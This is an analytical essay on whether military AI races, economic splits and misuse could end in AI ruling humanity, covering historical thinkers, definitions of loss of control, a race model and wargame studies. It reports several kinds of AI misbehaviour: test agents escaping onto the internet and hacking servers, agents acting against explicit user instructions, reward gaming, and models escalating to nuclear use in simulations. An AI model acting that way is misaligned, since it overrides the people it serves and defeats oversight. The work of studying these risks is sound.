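# Could militarisation, economic fragmentation and misuse of AI end in human subjugation? The arguments and their plausibility

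## The scenario in outline and where it came from

Since the nineteenth century, writers have wondered whether machines might one day govern the people who build them. This is now usually called an AI takeover, in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain the power to override human decisions, either by force or because so much already depends on them. Researchers mostly have in mind something less dramatic than the robot uprising shown in films. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, complain that films have misrepresented the concern by showing conscious machines that decide to destroy humanity.

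In one such scenario, governments afraid of falling behind their rivals hand more and more military decisions to AI. The world economy splits into hostile blocs, and within each society a gap opens between the people who own AI and the people whose work it has replaced. Some people use AI to do harm or take power. These changes weaken human control because commanders approve decisions they cannot check, workers lose the leverage that came from being needed, and rulers depend on fewer people's cooperation. Eventually, AI systems hold effective authority over people who have no realistic way to remove them. "Subjugation" means this lasting condition.

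Most steps in this chain describe people losing influence, possibly to other people. For example, a government that uses AI to watch everyone and needs nobody's consent is a tyranny run by humans. Only the last step puts AI systems in charge, so anyone who argues for the scenario needs a separate argument for that step.

### The terms

Militarisation is the spread of AI into weapons, intelligence, planning and command as rival states try to keep up with one another. A 2021 United Nations report described an early case in Libya, involving drones programmed to attack targets without needing a data link to an operator. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, treat this as possibly the first combat use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no further human intervention.

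Economic fragmentation can mean that the world economy splits into rival blocs, or that a society splits into owners of AI and people whose work it has replaced. The American restrictions of October 2022 on selling advanced AI chips to China were a step towards rival blocs. In 2025, researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab reported a possible early sign of the split within society: employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent in relative terms since late 2022, while total employment kept growing. The two splits need not happen together, because a bloc that stops trading with its rivals might, for a while, need more of its own workers.

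Misuse is deliberate use of AI by people to do harm or to seize or keep power. A fraudster who clones the voice of a victim's relative to extract money is misusing AI on a small scale. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment that shows how misuse could do harm on a large scale. Researchers changed a system for designing medicines to reward toxicity instead of penalising it, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. The researchers meant no harm, so this was not misuse, and the candidates were only computer-generated designs, a long way from actual weapons. But someone who did mean harm could make the same change.

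An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend, which can happen even if no one means harm. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a robot arm being trained to grasp a ball, with its success judged by camera. The arm learned to place its hand between the lens and the ball, which looked like a grasp and earned the same reward.

Such a mistake matters more in an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. A coding agent, for instance, takes a written request, edits the program, runs the tests and fixes any failures. The person who asked may look only at the result.

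Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that matter to them. It comes in degrees, and brief, partial versions have already happened. In the "flash crash" of 2010, which Whittlestone and Clarke use as an analogy for automated warfare, trading algorithms with too little oversight caused a trillion-dollar fall in the stock market over about 36 minutes. During a test at the AI company OpenAI in the summer of 2026, AI agents found an unexpected way to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked into another company's servers for days. Subjugation would differ from these accidents largely because it would last.

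People can also lose control of a system that does exactly what they ask, if they come to depend on it so heavily that turning it off would do too much harm.

### From Butler to Warwick

Dependence is the oldest part of the scenario. Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* was a letter published in a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper on 13 June 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Butler, later known as a novelist, treated machines as a new kingdom of life. He argued that they evolve through their usefulness to people, as animals do through natural selection, but much faster. He expected man to become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. In his view, people would probably be better off, because machines would still need humans to feed them, repair them and produce their young, and owners treat useful animals well. He nevertheless called for the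 immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if anyone thought this impossible, the servitude had already begun.

It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of this, since a footnote gives the knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe as an example of a rudimentary organ. The argument is also flawed, because people can be unable to give something up without taking orders from it. Britain could not have scrapped its steam engines in 1863 without ruin, yet the engines did not govern anyone. Butler did, however, describe very early an outcome in which people live comfortably but cannot reverse their dependence on machines.

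Alan Turing (1951), one of the founders of computer science, took up the idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He reasoned that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and he cited Butler's novel *Erewhon* for how it might look. He expected this to happen through superior intellect alone. He mentioned that intellectuals would fear for their jobs, but job loss plays no part in his account of how machines take control.

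Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, anticipated more of the scenario. He founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954) describes the automatic machine as the economic equivalent of slave labour, and says that anyone who competes with it must accept a slave's terms. Wiener predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". He thought automatic factories might take ten to twenty years to arrive in peacetime, but that a major war would bring them in less than five, because the army would take the workers and the nation would have to replace them. The Battle of Britain had similarly sped up the development of radar.

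The same book deals with misuse. A French friar, Père Dubarle, had imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that would predict how populations behave and let the state outplay everyone else. Wiener thought such a machine far too crude to rule by itself, but he worried that some group of people would use it to tighten their control over the rest.

War, displaced workers and misuse had therefore all been written about by the early 1950s, mostly in separate passages. Wiener explicitly argued for one connection between them, that war would speed up automation. He did not take the final step in the scenario, because he denied that the machines themselves would be in charge. His record as a forecaster is mixed. The war with Russia that was supposed to speed up automation never came, so that part of his forecast went untested. Automation spread anyway, but in the decades that followed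 the United States saw nothing like the unemployment of the 1930s.

By the time Wiener wrote *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article in *Science*, he was less confident that people would stay in control. He argued that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but too late to criticise it before it does damage. An operator with a working off switch may lack the information to know that he should use it. Wiener's example was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

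Wiener then applied the point to nuclear war. Nobody can collect enough experience of real nuclear war to train a machine on, so a machine that learns when to launch nuclear weapons would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win by those rules at the cost of national survival. Wiener was describing misalignment in a military setting, well before anyone used the word. He also compared the builders of such machines to slaveholders, who want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient and cannot fully have both. He now thought the dominance of machines that Butler had foreseen was coming nearer.

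Even so, Norbert Wiener did not combine machine takeover, job losses and military decisions into a single scenario. When *U.S. News & World Report* asked him about each in a February 1964 interview, "Machines Smarter Than Men?", he answered separately. He said machines could get the upper hand if people were too lazy or cowardly to decide things for themselves. He expected machines to take many more jobs, and said society would have to stop valuing people by their work. He called programming computers for nuclear war on artificial criteria of success "top-level foolishness".

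Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at Reading University, did combine two of the pressures in his book *March of the Machines* (1997), which holds that economic incentives drive automation forward while arms races push robotic weapons towards greater autonomy, and that people would find this hard to resist. *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997), an article published the day after the book, argues that an intelligent network that cannot act physically could take over only banking, the stock exchange and trade. If it controlled missiles and pilotless aircraft and could respond to attack without human action, it might decide to fire before the enemy did, particularly if the enemy had a similar system. Warwick argued that a side that switched its network off would leave itself exposed. He made a similar point about the internet, which he considered already too large and too necessary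 to turn off. He thought all this would lead to "a life of slavery".

The point about the off switch is the best thing in the article. It explains how rivalry between states could make a system impossible to remove even though nobody on either side wants to obey it, whereas Butler described only a general dependence. Much of the rest is assertion. Warwick took it as certain that machines would reach human intelligence and went straight from there to human farms and human pets. Publicity for the book promised robots with the brain power of cats within five years. John Durant, who reviewed the book for the *New Statesman*, objected that people use computers, not the other way round. Other critics thought that humans could turn some machines against any that rebelled. This is a serious objection, though it assumes that those machines would still take human orders.

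### Separate dangers, and then a combined one

Later academic work on AI risk tended to treat the dangers separately again, partly because its best-known argument did not depend on all of them. Vold and Harris set out that argument in steps. It is possible to build an AI system with a decisive advantage over human intelligence, and people may be unable to control it. A system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so its goals may conflict with human values. Almost any goal also gives a system reason to pursue certain sub-goals, some of which are likely to conflict with human interests. It follows that people could build AI that threatens humanity's existence. The argument, if sound, applies even in a peaceful world with full employment where nobody misuses AI. Vold and Harris present an AI arms race and the weaponisation of AI as two further arguments, which they discuss more briefly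 because nuclear weapons and other technologies raise similar problems.

Whittlestone and Clarke likewise list conflict, concentration of power and losing control of the future to AI under separate headings, though these risks are not fully separate. They note that countries and firms in a race have a reason to spend less on safety, which makes accidents more likely.

The 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues is the fullest catalogue of this kind. It sorts catastrophic risks by cause into four groups: malicious use, an AI race, accidents in organisations, and "rogue AIs" that people cannot control. It treats misuse and racing as separate dangers, each with its own hypothetical stories and remedies. The race has a military half and a corporate half, and the corporate half includes mass unemployment and dependence on AI, so militarisation and the displacement of workers fall in the same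 group. The overview has no separate section on the division of the world economy into blocs.

Near the end, Hendrycks and colleagues spend about a page on how the risks connect. They write that the sources of risk can "combine, trigger, and reinforce one another". For example, a company in a race might spend less on information security, someone might leak one of its systems, and a person with bad intentions might get hold of it. An arms race might also make weapons more autonomous, so that a later loss of control would kill more people. The paper offers these as illustrations and doesn't estimate how often one step would lead to the next.

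Accounts that focus on the combination of these risks are only a few years old. One is the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's work on accumulative risk, meaning risk from many smaller disruptions that add up and interact. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, describes her model as related and complementary to his own, and thinks that their different framing and evidence strengthen the case for taking models of this kind seriously (2025). They probably do strengthen it a little, because two philosophers reaching similar pictures by different routes gives some reason to think that the picture is coherent. It doesn't show that armies, firms and governments behave as the picture requires.

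Because the combination is so recent, support for one part of it does not carry over to the rest. Wiener could be right about speed and wrong about jobs, and Warwick's off switch could be a real problem even if misuse stays manageable. Anyone judging the scenario fairly therefore has to define the outcome first, because otherwise evidence of unemployment or harsh government can be mistaken for evidence of rule by AI. They then have to examine military competition, economic change and misuse separately, to see whether each takes control away from people, before considering how one pressure might worsen or hold back another. They also have to consider whether weakened control would become a loss that people cannot reverse. Estimating an overall probability comes last because it depends on how strongly the parts are correlated.

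## What would count as human subjugation

Writers on AI use "disempowerment" and "loss of control" for events of very different scale. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of people's conversations with AI assistants, applies "disempowerment" to events in a single conversation, such as a user submitting a public comment that does not reflect their values, even though they are still able to write one that does. This would be a serious problem if it happened to millions of people, but it would not show that AI systems govern anyone.

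"Loss of control" is an equally loose term. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report's definition is stricter, requiring that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes two recent mishaps that illustrate the difference. A coding agent wiped a production database after its user had told it to make no changes. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on people's behalf, bought something when its user had asked only for the cheapest option. On a broad reading, the European definition covers both mishaps, while the international one covers neither, since people regained control easily. Stix and colleagues worry that using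 the term loosely will raise false alarms and lead people to dismiss the real danger.

Much larger harms can mislead in the same way. A war that began with an AI error might kill millions and still leave the survivors in full control of what happened next. Such a war would be a grave failure of AI safety, but it would be poor evidence that AI will rule over people.

### Damage, endpoints and control

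Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sort cases by the damage they do. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to put a price on. They placed each on two axes: severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). This gave them three degrees:

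- **Deviation** causes some harm but is easy to contain. It stays below about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from the $1 billion at which the US Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event.
- **Bounded loss of control** does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell here.
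- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent. It begins at existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The other four scenarios fell here, and all four were human extinction.

The scale suits accidents better than subjugation. Stix and colleagues put human disempowerment outside their scope. They also used the same dollar estimate for both axes, because the scenarios contained too little detail to estimate persistence separately, so a case can score high on persistence only if it also causes a large economic loss. If AI systems governed a society permanently and profitably, that loss might be close to zero, and the case would fall near the bottom of the graph even though the people had lost control of their future for good.

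*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sorts outcomes by what survives. In extinction, no humans remain alive. In irreversible collapse, people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses its influence over civilisation's long-term direction and has no realistic means of regaining it, though people may remain healthy and prosperous. Subjugation is a narrower form of permanent disempowerment, because people could permanently lose their influence without any AI system acquiring it.

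Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish people's present influence from their prospects. Present influence, *H*, runs from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence). The prospect, *Q* = P(not *E* | *F*), is the probability of avoiding a permanent loss of agency (*E*) given some hazardous process involving AI (*F*). There is no agreed way to measure either, but the distinction is useful. By analogy, a country under a foreign occupation that is sure to end has a low *H* and a high *Q*. A country that still governs itself while dismantling every alternative to its AI systems has a high *H* and a falling *Q*, and is probably in more danger than it looks.

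Another distinction concerns how well people live. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. Under what they call relative disempowerment, people may stay rich or get richer while AI systems control a growing share of resources and make more of the decisions. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which now have better tools and wider audiences but little influence over the states around them. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, or to keep basic freedoms in a state that no longer needs them.

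The "relative" form is milder for people's living standards, but a comfortable population may be no more able to remove its rulers than a hungry one. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* distinguishes two losses. "Incapacitation" means losing the power to get food and shelter and build a good life, while "disenfranchisement" means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Subjugation requires disenfranchisement but not incapacitation.

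*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people who reliably receive whatever an AI system has chosen for them are not in control, because they did not set the goals. Chin and colleagues also insist on asking who has control and at what level. A delivery company can lose a truck and still deliver its parcels, but enough losses at a lower level can make the whole fail. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg ruptured five. Chin and colleagues list technology, politics, law, state finances, markets, science and morals as areas where humanity might most want to keep control. They add that people can lose control without AI gaining it. For example, courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence are less able to do their work,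 even though AI has not taken over their decisions.

### A four-question test

These distinctions suggest four questions to ask of any arrangement that might be subjugation:

1. Who makes the consequential decisions?
2. Can people revoke the arrangement?
3. How much of the world does it cover?
4. How long does it last?

Consequential decisions are those about law, force, public money and the rules for AI. A human signature on a decision does not show that a human made it. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea ran a "Tank Day" promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many Koreans took as mockery of the democracy movement. According to the company's investigation, as Chin and colleagues recount it, staff had asked a generative AI tool for a rhyming phrase. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some reportedly signed without opening the attachments,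 and the slogan was added later without further approval. A better test is whose view prevails when the people and the system disagree.

People must be able to revoke an AI system's authority in practice. A parliament may have the legal right to dismiss its AI administrators but have no one else who could do their work. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people who hand over a task lose nothing permanently if they keep the right to decide, a replacement for the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

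How much of the world AI systems rule matters because people can flee a single country and outsiders can intervene in it. AI systems that ruled one state would have subjugated its population, but human subjugation would require them to rule most of the world, or at least enough of it that nobody outside could help.

Duration is the hardest to judge, because nobody can observe permanence. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone claiming that the arrangement will last therefore has to give reasons why it would. History gives some grounds for expecting bad regimes to end. Kulveit and colleagues argue that past systems that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed because they relied on people to run them. If AI removed that reliance, history would be a weaker guide. A reasonable practical marker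 is that the arrangement has outlasted the people who set it up and survived at least one serious attempt to end it.

Whether a situation counts as subjugation depends on who holds authority and whether that authority can be revoked. Coverage is how much of humanity is subjugated, and duration determines whether the subjugation is a lasting condition or a temporary episode.

### Rule by AI and rule through AI

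A dictator who governs through AI police and AI administrators is still a human ruler. Bales likewise holds that even rule by the whims of a single person does not count as the disenfranchisement of humanity.

Proof that AI helps dictators watch and punish people does not settle whether those dictators would keep control of their AI systems, though the distinction may matter little to their subjects.

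*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post written in reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, the people at the top of a few states and companies will probably keep their power while everyone else loses it. There are only dozens of such people. They could have truthful AI advisers to warn them of trouble, and they have strong reason to stop competing before they lose control themselves. The author guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, despite a solution to the technical problem of alignment, is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. That figure deserves little weight because it comes from what the author calls very rough notes, but the reasoning deserves more, since anyone who predicts rule by AI has to explain how the people at the top lose power.

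Misalignment is the most obvious explanation. Even totalitarian states have needed human agents, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, and human agents can refuse orders. A ruler who replaces them with AI removes the people who might disobey him, but also the only people who could carry out his orders if the AI did not. If the AI systems turn out to be pursuing other goals, he has nobody to send against them, and most of what he knows about the country comes from their reports.

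Dependence could produce the same result more slowly, without any hidden aim in the systems. Rival governments move so fast that the ruler has no time to study the systems' plans, and he starts approving plans he doesn't understand. His successor has never governed any other way. Human rule has become AI rule once the ruler's orders take effect only when the systems would have done the same without them. A ruler could test for this by ordering something the systems advise against, or by replacing one of them. Their compliance would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a misaligned system might obey many small orders and still resist one that would remove it.

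### Four cases

The following cases are hypothetical, and the table gives a first answer to each question.

| Case | Who decides? | Can people revoke it? | Coverage | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm run largely by AI agents | Mostly AI | Yes | One company | Until owners, creditors or courts step in |
| A junta that governs through AI surveillance | The officers | The public cannot; the officers can | One country | Possibly decades |
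| A rich society whose people no longer influence policy | Unclear | Unclear | One country or many | Possibly indefinite |
| A state whose AI systems cannot be switched off without collapse | Depends on who sets the goals | Not quickly | One country | Until it builds a replacement |

The firm is the easiest case to settle. Its AI agents may set prices, hire staff and even write the strategy, but this is not subjugation, because its owners can replace them and its customers can leave. Chin and colleagues report that the AI assistant at Klarna, a payments company, handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and, by the company's account, did the work of 700 customer-service agents. Service then got much worse in unusual cases, and Klarna went back to hiring people. It could do so because there were still people to hire and it was still free to change course. If every firm automated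 at once and the skills disappeared, it would no longer be safe to conclude that people were not subjugated.

The junta has subjugated its people in the ordinary sense, and it may be harder to overthrow than older dictatorships because AI police do not defect to the protesters. But this is not rule by AI as long as the officers can overrule and replace their systems. The degree of control the officers keep over those systems would be a better indicator of a shift towards AI rule than the number of cameras in the streets.

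The rich society is the hardest case because its description leaves out who does influence policy. If a small group of owners does, the society is an oligarchy with generous benefits. Rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens, are already something like this. People run those states, so a government can stop needing its public without machines taking charge. But the society's politicians may also lack influence and only sign what AI systems draft. Kulveit and colleagues describe this possibility, in which people still vote and are nominally sovereign, but the real decisions are no longer connected to voters or even to politicians. An election could help show which case applies. If a party won on a promise to reverse a central policy but could not do so because no official or institution could act without the AI systems, the society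 would meet the first two conditions for subjugation, however well its people lived.

In the last case, the switch matters less than it seems. Like Britain with its steam engines in 1863, a state that can still change what its AI systems do depends on them but is not ruled by them. Chin and colleagues describe a worse situation, in which an organisation cannot change a system's goals because replacement would cost too much or because the system runs somewhere out of reach. People would then live under objectives they could no longer revise. At first, it might be fairer to say that the earlier government that chose those objectives ruled them. But over the years the system would meet more and more situations that its original instructions had not covered, and its choices about them would start to look like government.

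### Whether comfortable dependence counts

An obvious objection is that people who live well and want nothing changed are not subjugated, even if a test implies that they are. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, arguing that it might be a grave mistake not to hand control to well-aligned AI, because humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and the AI could make better decisions. People already trust surgeons and pilots with their lives, and are better off for it.

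The main reply comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy (unrelated to the American party), which *Digital Domination* (2025) applies to AI. On this view, freedom requires both living unimpeded and having what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls "antipower", the ability to exercise power in return over the people or institutions that govern you. The well-kept horse to which Butler compared future humans lacks antipower because its comfort lasts only as long as its owner chooses. Bales likewise describes a sense in which AI systems dominate people merely by being able to control them without regard for their interests, even if the systems never do so. He takes no side on whether this unused power should worry anyone, and he notes that some philosophers would not call it disempowerment.

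The reply shows that people in comfortable dependence are subjugated, but not that their dependence is bad. Someone who thinks freedom only means that nobody interferes can consistently call these people free, but would still have to admit that they cannot remove their rulers, which is what subjugation means here. The surgeon and the pilot give the objection little support, because a patient can refuse the operation and a pilot's authority ends when the plane lands. Someone who wants to hand many decisions to well-aligned AI can accept all of this, provided people keep a working way to take the decisions back.

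Consent cannot fully replace the power to refuse. A generation that agrees to an irrevocable arrangement also binds its children, who never agreed to it. The system may also be partly responsible for people's contentment with it. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment on about 5,000 users of the social network X, in which switching on the algorithmic feed shifted political attitudes in a conservative direction. The change persisted after users went back to a chronological feed. This effect is far from manufactured loyalty, but a system that ran schools, news and public services would have far more opportunity to shape attitudes than one that ranks posts. A survey in which people say they are happy with their AI administrators would therefore be weak evidence that they are free. A recent case in which they refused something important that the systems recommended, and the refusal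 held, would be better evidence.

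## Whether military competition pushes people out of decisions

Warwick thought that a state whose rival had automated its forces could not risk switching off its own systems. In a slower version of this argument, each side gives up a little human checking to keep pace with an enemy that has given up slightly more, until the people nominally in command have little left to contribute. This version does not require any machine to resist people.

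### From speed to dependence

The argument begins with a rival fielding systems that find targets and react faster, which leaves commanders less time. Human review then adds a delay that the enemy avoids. Officers keep the review but approve almost everything that reaches them. After years of this, they lack the skill and the independent information to overrule the system, even when they have the time.

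The need for speed has pushed people out of some decisions. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an order, because a human would be too slow. But that is one narrow decision, and the captain can turn the gun off. It is less clear that speed will also push people out of planning, intelligence and the choice of targets. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that US forces want AI in all of these, partly to decide faster and partly because they fear falling behind China.

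In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, the pressure on human decision-making came more from the number of targets than from the enemy's speed. The United States chose when to open the campaign. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the language model Claude, working inside a targeting system called Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. One officer reviewing them all without a break would have had 86 seconds for each. The actual time per target was presumably longer because many officers could share the work, but review could still become the bottleneck.

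The same war showed the harm that weak review can do. In late February, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The target database still listed the building as a naval facility. An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a digital tool that did not send data to the database. Officials reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the entry. US doctrine includes an optional check of the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether anyone carried it out.

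None of those failures required AI. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. So the skill was disappearing before language models arrived. Some targeting experts therefore want more automation, because a program that compared the database with public maps might have flagged the school. They may be right, but an army that has lost its human targeting skills has less to fall back on when the program is wrong.

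The claim that officers would approve whatever the system suggests depends on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. Rautenbach, in *Play to prevent*, warns that shorter decision times and lost skills probably magnify such biases, which tend to favour aggression. But *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a rebuilt military targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli personnel and, according to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), found strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm's advice, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. Explaining the advice reduced the aversion.

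This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to AI, but weaker evidence about what they will do after a year of working with a system that is usually right, under a commander who wants more strikes per day. The explanations may remove unreasonable distrust, but they may also lead an officer to dismiss a doubt that was correct.

Even a sceptical officer may see only what an AI system has selected. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) describes how an AI agent for battlefield management turns a commander's instruction into a set of tasks, then keeps collecting and ranking data until it reaches the goal, so the selection is made before the officer looks. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* is more hopeful about this shift, in which people hand over technical detail and, ideally, spend more time on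 questions such as whether an attack is lawful. Both could be true in the same headquarters, where an officer might have more time to consider the law but still rely on the system for the facts.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to explain why governments that understand these dangers would still cut back on checking. The model describes a race to build the first very powerful AI, but the reasoning applies to other races in which caution slows competitors down.

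There are *n* teams, and the rules are these:

- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

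Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. That costs *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

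*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

provided that *μ* is smaller than *en*. Otherwise every team chooses complete safety.

Suppose two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 both start at a safety level of 0.8. If one drops to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 per cent. The better odds add 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 to its expected payoff and the extra risk subtracts 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the team gains by cutting safety. Its rival has the same incentive, and they keep undercutting each other until safety reaches 0.5, where the gain from a further cut equals the loss. At that point there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster that neither team wants.

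With five teams and the same settings, the risk is 80 per cent. With two teams and half the enmity, it falls to zero. Under the formulas, the risk for the two hostile teams rises to about 67 per cent if they know their own capabilities, or everyone's.

The model's assumptions matter more than its percentages. The model has a single finishing line, and a team gains nothing of its own by reaching it second. Teams choose their level of safety once, cannot make binding agreements, and always lose speed by being careful. Armies differ on most of these points. Wars have no single finishing line, and stocks of weapons, training and allies may matter far more than the few minutes lost to review. In the model, that would mean a high *μ* and a safer race. Caution can also make an army stronger, and if review stops it from wasting missiles or hitting its own troops, it is wrong to subtract *s* from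 *c*.

Other differences make the military case worse. The model stops at an enmity of 1, whereas some governments might prefer a shared disaster to an enemy's victory. Armies can also keep adjusting over many years, so a cut that looked temporary may become permanent. The result is useful mainly because it shows that sensible people can race into danger even when they understand the risk and wish their own side no harm, though it does not show that they will.

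### Language models in simulated crises

Military competition might lead armies to delegate decisions to AI. In separate experiments, researchers studied what could happen if they did by having language models play national leaders.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight invented nations over 14 days. In each run, a single model played all eight, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models, which are now obsolete, showed some escalation, often sudden and hard to predict, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. In a brief for policymakers, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), the same researchers point out that the worst results came from the only model without human-feedback training, which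 developers use to make models follow instructions and avoid harm.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of the experiment to see whether ordinary users could limit a model's escalation. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Adding fewer than 50 words to the prompt, telling the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting, cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear actions. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result does show that much of the aggression came from the set-up. But it also means that a great deal could depend, in a crisis, on a sentence that a tired staff officer might leave out of the prompt.

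In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal gesture to complete surrender. All-out nuclear war happened only three times, twice because the simulation added a random accident to an already extreme choice.

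In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found far more restraint. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, varying the country and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

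Part of the gap arises because each game involves many decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of two-player games lasting 16 turns, which have 32 decisions, would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design. Payne's models faced an opponent who fought back, in a game with winners and losers, while those of Jensen and colleagues answered one question at a time. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, a paper about their own wargame with AI players, League and Dawson (2026) argue that nobody yet knows what causes escalation and that researchers should find out.

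Payne's finding about deadlines is the most relevant to the argument about speed. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use only 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in every game and won three-quarters of them. The scenarios with deadlines also had different plots, so Payne cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Still, a model that seems restrained in tests without time pressure may give more dangerous advice in a crisis, when commanders have less time to question it.

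Inconsistency is a problem too. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues also report that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese.

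None of this shows that models are worse than people, because no humans played. The best comparison is still *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between American and Chinese vessels near Taiwan, and had three GPT models simulate teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 matched how often the experts chose 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 matched 10 and GPT-4o matched 9, so the newer models were less like the experts. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, although some made more use of a new AI weapon.

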